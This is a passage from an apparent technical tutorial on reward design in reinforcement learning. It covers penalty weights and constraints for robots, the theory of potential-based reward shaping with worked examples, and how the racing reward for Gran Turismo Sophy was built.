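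The exact weights mattered less than one might expect. In the button task without an effort term, every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% success, though training took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. A weight of 0.25 was too small. When the arm had to follow a moving target and could collect the bonus at every step, a weight of 8 made it less accurate than a weight of 1 or less. The effort term was the most sensitive to its weight. Effort weights above 10 stopped the arm from completing the button task under three of the four effort formulas, or left it pressing only the nearest button. Selder and colleagues recommend starting without an effort term and adding one only if the arm trembles or moves erratically.

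Miller's experience was much less encouraging. She spent "endless months" adjusting weights for robot hands and now avoids it. This may be because bouncing a ball or rotating two balls in one hand is harder to describe by a distance than pressing a button. But she agrees that guidance has to extend far enough to affect the untrained robot, for the same reason that a command of 2 m/s doesn't help a robot that can't yet walk.

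### Limits in place of weights

A penalty on torque still lets the robot overload a motor if the extra speed adds more reward than the penalty subtracts, so the engineer has to find a weight that prevents this. A constraint sets a limit instead. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) argue that limits are easier to choose because they have physical meanings. An engineer can look up a joint's safe range in the robot's description file, but has no such source for how heavily to weight torque against speed.

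One research team kept three reward terms and turned the other requirements into more than ten constraints. Their training method adds a penalty that rises steeply as the policy's average for a constrained quantity approaches its limit. They trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot this way to cross difficult ground, retuning only one reward weight. They say that tuning an ordinary walking reward often takes several months.

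The simplest way to enforce a limit is to end the episode when the robot breaks it. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) tried this in *CaT* on Solo, a small four-legged robot, and the robot earned no reward at all. They set more than 60 limits, and an untrained robot breaks some of them almost constantly, so its episodes end before it can learn. The sparse reward for lifting a cube failed in much the same way.

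Their own method makes the loss proportional to the violation. At each step it calculates

δ = p × (size of the violation ÷ largest recent violation)

for every limit and takes the highest value. It then multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ, while the simulation carries on. With p = 0.25, a violation half as large as the worst recent one gives δ = 0.125. Ten such steps in a row leave the robot with 26% of its future reward. A smaller violation costs less, so the robot can learn its way back within the limits. For contacts by the body or knees and for excessive foot forces, p is always 1. For everything else it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which is another curriculum for penalties.

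In simulation on flat ground, this method scored 683 points and broke a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 points and 8% for a more complicated constraint method. The trained policy also climbed stairs and a high platform on the real robot. The engineer still has to choose p and the limits. The motor determines the torque limit, but a limit on how long a foot stays in the air is a stylistic choice, and Chane-Sane and colleagues switched such limits off on rough ground.

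### Weights that adjust themselves

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, keep the weighted sum but let the robot's own movements set the weights. In their method, ROGER, the engineer supplies a threshold for each penalty, such as a tilt of 0.2 radians, or roughly 10°. With one penalty, the weights are

penalty weight = (estimated tilt ÷ threshold)², up to a maximum of 1

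speed weight = 1 − penalty weight

At half the threshold, speed has a weight of 0.75 and tilt 0.25. At the threshold, speed has no weight and the robot learns only to straighten up. The estimate allows for random variation, so the weights shift before the robot is in danger.

A simulated 60 kg four-legged robot trained with a reward for speed alone reached about 0.6 m/s but tilted by more than 30° during training. With a carefully chosen fixed penalty, it stayed within the tilt threshold almost throughout, at about 0.3 m/s. With ROGER, it reached 0.6 m/s and crossed the threshold once in 50,000 steps. The real robot then learned to walk from scratch five times, in about an hour each time, without falling.

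The controller contributed to this success. It generated rhythmic leg movements and kept the sideways hip joints fixed, so the robot was steadier than one that starts with random actions. The method also assumes that the best behaviour has penalties near zero, which is true for tilt but not for torque, since no robot walks without torque. A simulated one-legged hopper breaks this assumption and is much less stable. With ROGER, it still travelled 20% further than with the standard reward and used 57% less torque, but ROGER couldn't prevent falls.

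### Recorded motion and shorter lists

Many reward terms describe what natural movement looks like, and a recording of a person moving can replace them. The engineer adapts the recording to the robot's body and rewards the robot for following it. *OmniRetarget* (2025), a method for preparing such recordings, needed only five reward terms to train policies that worked on a real humanoid without further training. The paper attributes many of the extra terms in earlier work to poor recordings, with flaws such as feet that slide or pass through the floor. Morgenstein credits recorded motion for the smoothest humanoid demonstrations, and contrasts them with robots that take small, hesitant steps because their reward penalized falling most heavily. However, Kim and colleagues point out that following recordings limits the robot to the movements in the data.

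Other researchers use fewer terms. Seo and colleagues use fewer than ten, compared with more than 20 in other humanoid rewards they cite. Their terms cover tracking of speed and turning, foot height, a default pose, foot alignment, an upright body, smooth actions and a bonus for staying up. They also train on mirror images of the robot's experience, which encourages an even gait without another reward term. Two humanoid models learned to walk on rough ground under random pushes in 15 minutes on one graphics card. The researchers compared training algorithms, not numbers of reward terms, so their results show that a short list can be enough but not that a longer one is worse.

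*STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), which is unrelated to the reward-design method of the same name, changes the tracking term. A humanoid needs outside cameras or a well-calibrated estimator to measure its own speed, so a speed reward is hard to use outside a simulator. *STRIDE* instead rewards the robot for following a commanded pattern of acceleration, which its onboard motion sensor can measure. Two simulated humanoids learned to walk from 14 minutes of experience, but the aim is to train directly on real robots.

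### When the reward is not the problem

A policy that earns a high reward in simulation can fail immediately on the real robot. Hwangbo and colleagues trained policies with the same procedure and reward weights but three different models of ANYmal's motors. The first model assumed that the motors respond instantly and perfectly, and the second was a detailed set of equations that they had adjusted for more than a week. With either of these, the real robot shook violently and fell before completing a single step. The third model was a neural network that learned the motors' behaviour from less than four minutes of measurements. With it, the robot walked for five minutes without a failure.

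Menlo reports the same lesson from Asimov. Changing the reward didn't make the policy work on the robot, which walked only after the team had made the simulated motors, sensor timing and policy inputs more like those on the hardware. NVIDIA's guide advises engineers to correct the simulation rather than adjust the reward when the real robot behaves differently. Morgenstein says that most of the struggling laboratories he has seen had measured their robots poorly. These are practitioners' judgements, not controlled comparisons, but they agree with Hwangbo's experiment.

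The problem can also be in the sensors or the training algorithm. Rudin and colleagues limited the real ANYmal to 0.6 m/s because its terrain map was too inaccurate for faster walking. Miller struggled with a basic task for weeks, repeatedly adjusting the reward, until an automated search over the algorithm's settings solved it.

The reward affects whether a policy trained in simulation works on hardware. A simulator with too much friction can hide rapid, noisy commands that a real motor can't follow. NVIDIA's team considers the action-rate penalty the most important term for preventing such commands, and adds it gradually once the robot can do the task.

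## Adding guidance that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Many terms in a robot's reward, such as the reach term for the cube, are only hints. Adding them is called reward shaping. The idea goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who taught animals complex behaviour by guiding them through simple steps. But a hint can change which behaviour scores best. One way of writing hints provably avoids this, and it works for almost any hint about how promising a situation is.

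### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

The designer starts with a potential function, Φ, which gives every state a score for how promising it is. A common choice is minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary one, where γ is the discount factor used in training. Moving to a clearly better state earns something, and moving back loses it again.

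Take a corridor in which the agent starts three steps from the goal, with γ = 0.9 and Φ equal to minus the distance.

| Move | Calculation | Shaping reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 3 steps away to 2 | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 | 1.2 |
| From 2 steps away to 1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 | 1.1 |
| From 1 step away to the goal | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 1.0 |
| Back from 2 steps away to 3 | 0.9 × (−3) + 2 | −0.7 |

An agent that goes straight to the goal collects 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 3.0, after discounting. Suppose another agent takes a step forward, a step back and then three steps forward. Its discounted shaping rewards are

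1.2 − 0.63 + 0.97 + 0.80 + 0.66 = 3.0

An agent that paces between the first two squares forever also collects 3.0, as does one that never leaves the start and receives 0.3 per step.

The bonus in Knox's grid example pays 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for any other step. In the corridor, the straight path then earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Pacing earns 1 on every other step, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal would raise the straight path only to 3.52. The goal would have to be worth more than about 3.7 before arriving beat every kind of pacing. (An agent learning to ride a bicycle fell into a similar loop in a well-known experiment from 1998.)

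### Why every path earns the same

Writing out the discounted shaping rewards for three steps shows where the constant 3.0 comes from:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These pairs cancel, and only the two ends of the path remain. For an episode of N steps,

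shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. The other extra term disappears if the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends. In a task that never ends, that term shrinks towards 0 as N grows, provided the potential stays bounded.

Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount. With a reward of 10 at the goal, the original returns in the corridor are 8.1 for the straight path, 6.6 for the path with a step back and 0 for endless pacing. Shaping adds 3.0 to each, giving 11.1, 9.6 and 3.0, so their order and the gaps between them don't change.

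Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a shaping reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, a property called policy invariance. It also holds when the environment involves chance, because the cancellation works on every path and therefore on average. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, adds that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal, because shaping changes every policy's expected return from any state s by −Φ(s). The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

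The 1999 paper also proved that any other form of added reward changes the best policy in at least some environment. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions or what it rewards therefore needs this form to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

A designer who knows the task can safely use some rewards that are not differences of potentials. In the corridor, a penalty of 1 for each step away from the goal is not a difference of potentials, because a step forward and a step back add up to a loss, but it still leaves the straight path optimal. The same penalty could do harm in a maze whose only route leads away from the goal for many steps, because staying put might score better than reaching the goal. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every nontrivial environment has rewards outside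 the potential-based form that leave the best behaviour unchanged.

### Where the episode ends

The rule about setting the potential to 0 at the end of an episode is easy to miss, because a formula such as a distance gives a value for every state, including final ones. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can move from one state to either of two final states. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0 before the move, the shaped reward is 900 for entering the first state and 109 for entering the second. The agent learns to choose the first state, which gives no real reward, for any γ above about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to 0 restores the rewards of 0 and 100.

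Grześ also applies the rule to episodes that stop at a time limit, since the agent's actions determine where it is when time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in any episode that continues past it.

The rule can cause a problem early in training when potentials are negative. Suppose falling into a pit next to the start of the corridor ends the episode. The fall raises the potential from −3 to 0 and immediately earns a shaping reward of 3.0, while a step towards the goal earns 1.2. Both routes earn the same total discounted shaping reward, and the reward at the goal still makes the straight path best, but an agent that has not yet found that reward may learn to prefer the pit.

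### Shaping as a head start

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate of the return for each action in each state. After every step it calculates an error, which is the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, minus the old estimate. It then adds a fraction of this error to the old estimate.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with every estimate at 0. The other receives no shaping but starts with each estimate equal to the potential of its state. When both take the first step along the corridor, where the ordinary reward is 0, their errors are

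with shaping: 1.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.2

with the head start: 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2

Wiewiora proved that the errors also match at every later step if both learners have the same experience. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Nearly all learners choose actions by comparing estimates, so the two behave identically.

A potential is therefore a first guess at the returns. If the agent keeps its value estimates in a table, the designer can enter the guess there and leave the reward alone. A neural network has no such table, so shaping rewards are more useful there. Wiewiora warned that in tasks with a goal to reach, a guess that is too low can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

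The ideal guess is V*, the return that the best policy would get from each state. With a reward of 10 at the end of the corridor, V* is 8.1, 9 and 10 for the three squares. If the designer uses these values as the potential, every step forward has a total reward of exactly 0, and a step back from the middle square has a total reward of about -1.7. The agent can then tell good moves from bad ones by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew V* would hardly need to train anything, but a rough estimate can also help. Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid where each move goes the intended way about 80% of the time, estimating V* as minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

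Even with V* as its potential, an agent can fail to learn if its value estimates start at the wrong level. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found this on a 25-by-25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent soon learned the task when all estimates started at 0, but had not learned it after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If estimates start too high, each action turns out worse than expected, and the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. If they start too low, the first action it tries looks better than the untried ones, and the agent tends to stick with it.

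Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode. This doesn't change which states look better than others, but it changes the individual rewards. In the corridor, adding 3 turns the potentials −3, −2 and −1 into 0, 1 and 2:

| Event | Original potential | Potential raised by 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step forward | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Second step forward | 1.1 | 0.8 |
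| Step into the goal | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Standing still one step from the goal | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Discounted total for any path to the goal | 3.0 | 0 |

Standing still near the goal now costs something, but so does arriving, and the reward at the goal has to outweigh that.

Müller and Kudenko chose the constant shift to cancel the ordinary reward for each step and any mismatch with the agent's starting estimates. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it gets −1 per step. A shift that added 1 to the reward for each step gave the best policies, and the only other shift they tried that solved the task reliably was 0. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and gets +1 per step. Shifts that lowered the reward or left it unchanged helped, but every shift that raised it kept performance near zero. On a grid with −1 per step, an agent using the recommended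 shift learned very quickly in some runs and failed completely in others. The large negative potentials had made any ending attractive, including running out of time, and in the failed runs the agent kept returning to a square where time had once run out.

### Changing potentials and arbitrary advice

The cancellation still works if the potential changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that it is enough to use each state's potential at the time the agent arrives there:

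F = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t)

The value added on arrival is then the value subtracted on departure. A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a one-off change in the starting estimates, but it lets the agent use its current estimate of the return as the potential, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) proposes, so nobody has to design one. Learning has been faster in some environments and slower in others.

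In *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wiewiora and colleagues (2003) extended the potential to pairs of states and actions, so a designer can recommend an action rather than a state. After the cancellation, −Φ(s, a) remains, and it depends on the action the agent is choosing. The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back to its value estimates for the actions before comparing them, or the advice can change the final policy.

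In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a more ambitious method, meant to turn any advice into a safe shaping reward. It learned a potential during training so that the differences in potential came to match the advice. In one test, the agent had to cross a grid from the top left to the bottom right, and the advice was a reward of 1 for each move right or down. The agent learned faster. The potential started at 0 for every action, so the researchers argued that there was nothing to add back.

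Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. The cancellation leaves behind the potential's current value, and its starting value is irrelevant. Once the differences match the advice, the agent is receiving the advice as extra reward, with no protection against bad advice. The problem had not shown up in the original tests because they used only good advice. Their correction restored the guarantee, but then good advice no longer sped up learning. They recommend using the advice to influence the choice of actions early in training, then reducing that influence to zero so that the agent finishes training on the original reward alone.

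These conversions can also be too weak for hard exploration problems. Forbes and colleagues tested several on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game whose points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. None of the converted bonuses beat the plain bonus. One conversion lets the agent collect the bonus throughout an episode and then subtracts the total at the last step. Forbes and colleagues got better results by adjusting the bonus only where it would otherwise change which action looks best.

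### Where the speed-up comes from

Much of robotics uses policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based shaping doesn't change the average update of a basic policy-gradient method. Shaping changes the return from state s by −Φ(s) whichever action the agent picks there, so on average it favours no action.

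This guidance can still change how noisy the updates are. In the corridor, the straight path has a return of 8.1 and the path with a step back has a return of 6.6. Using V* as the potential changes these returns to 0 and −1.5, and the smaller numbers tend to make the updates steadier. Using the negative distance instead changes them to 11.1 and 9.6, which tends to make the updates noisier.

Shaping can still help an arm that never lifts its cube, even if the complete shaped return is the same whether an attempt ends near the cube or far from it. An algorithm that compared only complete returns couldn't tell which attempt was better, but PPO and Q-learning look at one step or a short stretch and predict the rest. An untrained network's predictions are uninformative. If they are all close to 0, a step forward in the corridor looks like a gain of 1.2 and a step back like a loss of 0.7, so the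 agent can learn from each step before it has ever reached the goal. As training continues, the network learns to predict the shaping too, and once its predictions are accurate, shaping no longer affects the updates. Shaping should therefore help most at the start of training, and when the ordinary reward is sparse.

Real training programs also do things that the theorem doesn't cover. Many rescale the rewards during training, for example, or reuse experience stored when the potential was different. The classical proof assumes a fixed potential, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats whether the guarantee still holds under such conditions as a separate question.

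### A running humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested shaping on a simulated two-legged robot that had to run at commanded speeds of up to about 3.5 m/s. Their basic reward covered speed, turning, smooth movement, torque, joint limits and falls. They added three terms to encourage the robot to keep its body upright, keep it 0.60 m above the ground, and move its legs symmetrically without turning them in or out. One version rewarded good posture directly at every step, as most walking rewards do. The other used the same formulas as potentials and rewarded only improvements in posture.

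They trained each version ten times, along with the basic reward alone. All three reached similar performance within 1,000 updates, or about half an hour. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher on the basic reward. These small differences fit the argument about where the speed-up comes from, because the basic reward was already dense. The more noticeable benefit was consistency, as the variance between the ten runs was 0.95 with potentials, compared with 1.9 with direct hints and 2.0 with no hints.

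The hints did change how the robot ran. With the basic reward alone, it often turned its legs inward, perhaps because that helped it avoid falling early in training, and it frequently fell on fast turns. Both kinds of hint fixed this. The theorem allows this because it concerns only the best possible policy, which training rarely finds. The body's average height was 0.596 m with direct hints, almost exactly as specified, but it settled at 0.639 m with potentials.

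The two kinds of hint differed most when Jeon and colleagues varied each hint's weight from a tenth of its chosen value to ten times that value. Direct hints with large weights made the robot run worse, especially the hint for staying upright, since a runner's body naturally leans and sways. Potential-based hints gave similar results across most of the range, which could save an engineer a lot of tuning.

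However, what they tested was not quite the form in the theorem. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is already perfectly upright has a posture potential of 1 and can't improve it, so each further step costs it 0.01. More generally, any improvement smaller than about 0.01 counts as a loss at that point, and this robot takes 100 steps a second. Jeon and colleagues found that training could become unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor, and accepted that this gives up the guarantee. The discounted sum of this version is

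−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of the potentials of all later states)

Apart from the constant, this is a direct hint with a hundredth of the weight. The direct hints in the experiment had weights of 5, 2 and 1, while the potential-based ones had weights of 1, equivalent to a direct weight of 0.01. Even when the potential-based weights were ten times larger, the lasting push towards a particular posture was only a tenth as strong as the weakest direct hint, so some of the insensitivity comes from how weak that push was. A direct hint that fades during training, like the one Behboudian and colleagues recommend for advice, would have been an informative comparison.

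### Lava, walls and a narrow view

The quality of the potential matters more when the ordinary reward is sparse. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) did 160 training runs on two small navigation tasks, with the main comparisons fixed beforehand. The agent has to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. A line of wall or lava with a single gap blocks the way, and its position changes every episode. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area of nearby squares.

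They trained PPO agents with the task reward alone, with an added potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, or with one based on the shortest route around obstacles. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, so a higher figure means faster or more reliable learning.

| Task and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-route potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
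| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, the shortest-route potential helped with both views, though with the larger view its advantage over the task reward alone was only just statistically significant. An agent without shaping soon learned to stay out of the lava but often failed to find the gap. The shortest route leads through the gap, while a straight line usually leads into the lava. Calculating the shortest route requires a map of the whole grid, which the agent never sees. A simulator can provide this map during training, just as it provides the distance from a robot's hand to a cube.

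With the wall, agents learned well without shaping, so shaping could add little. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning. The shortest-route potential did even worse on average, because three of its ten runs never learned the task. With so few runs, the difference between the two potentials could be chance.

Setting the final potential to 0 also rewarded the agent for stepping into lava. Halfway to the goal, that step earned a shaping reward of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 29% with the shortest-route potential and 23% without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58%, 43% and 19%. These deaths only waste time in a simulator, but similar failures could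 damage a real robot during training, and a guarantee about the final policy would not prevent that.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a naive bonus that rewarded each reduction in straight-line distance but did not penalize increases. All 20 runs failed. The agents circled until time ran out, collecting about 11 points of bonus per episode, compared with 2 to 2.5 for a timed-out episode under the straight-line potential. The bonus used the same distances as the potential, so it failed because it did not penalize retreat.

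The three failed runs with the wall are harder to explain. Those agents also went in loops, and a negative potential gives a small reward for every step spent far from the goal, like the 0.3 for standing still in the corridor. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected more total reward, before discounting, than episodes that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore raised the potential by a constant, as Müller and Kudenko suggest, so that standing still was penalized. Two of ten new runs still never learned, whereas every run without shaping learned. The small rewards therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

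### Preserving the wrong objective

Policy invariance keeps the best behaviour the same even when the original objective is flawed, so shaping can't replace the checks on the objective itself. In the SAPIEN cube program, hovering just below the finishing height can earn more than finishing. Potential-based guidance adds the same amount to the return of both behaviours, so it doesn't remove hovering's advantage, and the arm may learn to hover sooner. Likewise, under the driving reward of Jaeger and colleagues, a crash halfway scores 49 points more than staying parked, and no potential that follows the rule about endings can change that gap.

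A designer shouldn't turn every reward term into a potential. The reach term for the cube is a good candidate because, when it is given directly, a hand that waits near the cube keeps collecting reward at every step. As a potential, it gives about 0.8 in total for bringing the hand from 30 cm away to 2 cm, and almost nothing for waiting. But the result of 0.639 m suggests that a potential is the wrong tool when a humanoid's body has to stay at 0.60 m, perhaps to fit under an obstacle.

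The same goes for penalties that protect the hardware. If a penalty on joint speed is rewritten as a potential, the robot loses reward when its legs speed up and regains it when they slow down. Over a whole episode, a robot that thrashes its legs therefore loses no more reward than one that moves smoothly.

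## Writing a reward for racing

A racing driver alone on a track aims only for the shortest lap time, which a stopwatch measures exactly. Against other drivers, the aim is to finish first without driving unfairly, and human judges decide what counts as unfair. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to put both aims into one reward. The agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, drives in Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation game with realistic physics, and raced some of the world's best players in July and October 2021. Its reward is a hand-tuned weighted sum of up to eight terms, six of which penalize bad driving.

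### From lap time to distance

A reward based on lap time would come only once per lap. A fast lap of Lago Maggiore, one of the three tracks, takes about 114 seconds, and Sophy sets its steering and pedals ten times a second, so more than 1,100 decisions would share a single reward. The designer could instead give a constant penalty for every step, as in Knox's grid example. That penalty accurately represents the goal, but over five training runs on Maggiore, the average lap took more than 130 seconds with it and 114.47 seconds with the team's own reward.

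The main term of that reward is progress. The program projects the car's position onto the nearest point of the track's centre line, measures the distance l from the start to that point, and pays

progress = l′ − l

where l′ is the new distance. A car travelling at 180 km/h earns 5 per step, and driving backwards loses what driving forwards earned. On a circuit the metres keep adding up lap after lap, so this is the objective itself and not a hint added to another one.

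The progress term comes from Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Progress would be a very good substitute for lap time if every metre counted equally, because covering more distance in a fixed time and covering a fixed distance in less time both require going faster. But discounting makes later metres count less. With the γ of 0.982 that Fuchs and colleagues used for the faster of their two cars, a metre gained ten seconds from now is worth only 0.16 of a metre gained immediately. A driver who brakes for a corner gives up metres now for a better exit later, so an agent that discounts strongly has too little reason to brake. With Sophy's γ of 0.9896, a metre gained ten seconds from now is worth 0.35 of an immediate one.

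Rewarding progress along the track was enough to produce very fast driving. Fuchs and colleagues' agent beat the best of more than 50,000 human players on one track by 0.15 seconds. Sophy learned to get around a track within hours and was faster than 95% of the players in a reference set within a day or two. It then needed at least nine more days of training to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap time.

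### Walls and corners

When Fuchs and colleagues trained with a reward for progress alone, the car didn't brake for sharp bends. It ground along the wall, which turned it round the bend without a penalty. Adding a fixed penalty for touching the wall didn't work either. The agent ignored a small penalty, and with a large one it braked fully and stood still, as a walking robot does when its penalties are too high. A penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed worked. The car's kinetic energy also grows with the square of its speed, so the penalty is small for brushing a wall slowly and large for a fast impact.

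Sophy's reward has the same kind of wall penalty and adds one for leaving the track. Because the program measures progress along the centre line, a car that cuts straight across a bend would jump ahead on that line. Sophy therefore earns no progress while three or more tyres are out of bounds, and it also receives

off-course penalty = −(seconds off course) × (speed in km/h)²

Before weighting, a tenth of a second off course scores −1,000 at 100 km/h and −9,000 at 300 km/h, and penalties this large can make training unstable. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h and corners are easy to cut, the team multiplied the time off course by the speed instead of its square, and doubled the penalty at two difficult chicanes (tight sequences of bends). On the other two tracks, a further term penalised the car when its tyres slid in a direction they weren't pointing.

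Removing the off-course penalty made the agent slower on Maggiore, even though it could then cut corners freely. Its average lap rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%. The best human lap there in the July event was 114.466 seconds, so 0.6 seconds is a large loss at this level.

### Rewarding a pass

With other cars on the track, progress alone taught the agent to follow. If the car ahead was fast enough, staying behind it earned almost as many metres as passing it and avoided the risk of a crash. The team added a term for gaining ground on each nearby opponent:

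passing reward = old gap − new gap

The gap is the distance from the agent forward to the opponent, and it is negative when the opponent is behind. The reward term applies to opponents up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. Closing the gap from 30 metres to 28 earns the agent 2 points, and falling back to 30 loses them. The agent therefore can't collect points by dropping back and catching up again, and it has a reason to defend its position.

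The team tested the passing reward in races between two groups of four cars. At the events, first through eighth place earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so two equal groups would score 19.5 each on that scale. Against a slightly weakened Sophy, the full design scored 19.73. Without the passing reward, the score fell to 14.88, the largest drop in that set of tests.

### Sportsmanship

A little accidental contact is normal in racing. Stewards review each serious incident and decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty. In this game, a penalized driver must slow to 100 km/h in certain zones for a set time. The stewards' rules are ambiguous, and their decisions depend on context, such as how the contact affected each car. The game sends the agent a signal when cars touch, but the signal doesn't include who was to blame.

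Wurman and colleagues tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it caused, using several formulas that assigned blame for each collision as it happened. Their attempts to model blame more accurately produced agents that stewards and test drivers judged much too aggressive. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that any such formula excuses some collisions, and an agent that practises for thousands of hours will find these and use them whenever they help it pass.

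For the final races, the team stopped trying to judge fault and penalised every collision, with extra penalties for the kinds stewards were most likely to punish.

| Penalty | When it applies | Size before weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any collision | The agent's car touches another car, whoever is to blame | 1 |
| Rear-end | The agent's car touches a car in front of it | Square of the difference in velocity |
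| Unsporting collision (Sarthe only) | The agent hits a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or is in any collision in a bend unless an opponent ran into it from behind | 1 |

The first penalty is unfair because it applies even when a careless opponent rams the agent. But it covers every kind of contact and gives the agent a reason to leave room for other drivers' mistakes. The other two penalties bring back a crude judgement of blame. Because they can only add to the first, an error in them at worst makes the total penalty for a collision too small.

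The weight of the first penalty still has to be right. Collisions were hard to avoid at Sarthe, and when the team raised this penalty alone there, the agent became very timid. They introduced the unsporting-collision penalty to discourage the worst contacts without that side effect. In their replies to referees, which *Nature* published as a *Peer Review File*, they describe a timid agent as one that is afraid to pass and gives up its own line through a bend to get out of an opponent's way.

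To measure the trade-off, the researchers ran ten seven-lap races at Sarthe for each version of the reward, again with four cars against four. They recorded the team score and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might earn a penalty. Removing parts of the collision penalties made the agent notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged all the versions with reduced penalties much too unsportsmanlike.

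One referee thought the long discussion of etiquette only said that certain collisions are not allowed, and suggested cutting it. The team replied that this was not strictly true, because the definition of an acceptable collision is imprecise and depends on context. That is a fair explanation of why the problem is hard, but the reward they raced with is much closer to the referee's description than to how a steward would reason. People made the remaining judgements when they chose which trained driver to race.

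### Opponents and practice

The same reward can produce different driving manners depending on who the agent trains against. Many game-playing programs learn by playing copies of themselves, but Wurman and colleagues found this inadequate for racing. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. An agent that has only raced copies of itself hasn't learned to allow for this, so it hits the human's car and gets the penalty. In chess or Go, one player's poor move can't put the other player at fault.

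They therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers. Sophy became too aggressive when it trained against the built-in drivers alone, and not competitive enough when it trained against an aggressive opponent. An engineer who saw only the resulting behaviour might well have tried to correct either fault by changing the collision weights.

Some skills need an opponent's cooperation to practise. In a slingshot pass, a driver follows another car closely on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then uses the extra speed to pull out and overtake. The chance may come a few times in a race or never. If the opponent always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left. The team set up such situations deliberately, with advice from a retired competitive player. In some, they used simple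 controllers to keep the opponents on a chosen side of the track.

Without the slipstream exercises, the team score fell from 19.73 to 18.57. It fell further, to 16.73, when the team also stored all experience in one pool instead of keeping a separate pool for each exercise and drawing a fixed proportion from each. Random draws from one pool could leave an exercise under-represented for a while, and the agent would lose that skill. Removing only the simple controllers lowered the score slightly, to 19.41. The agent therefore needed enough chances to pass before it could learn the skill from a reward for passing.

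### Choosing which driver to race

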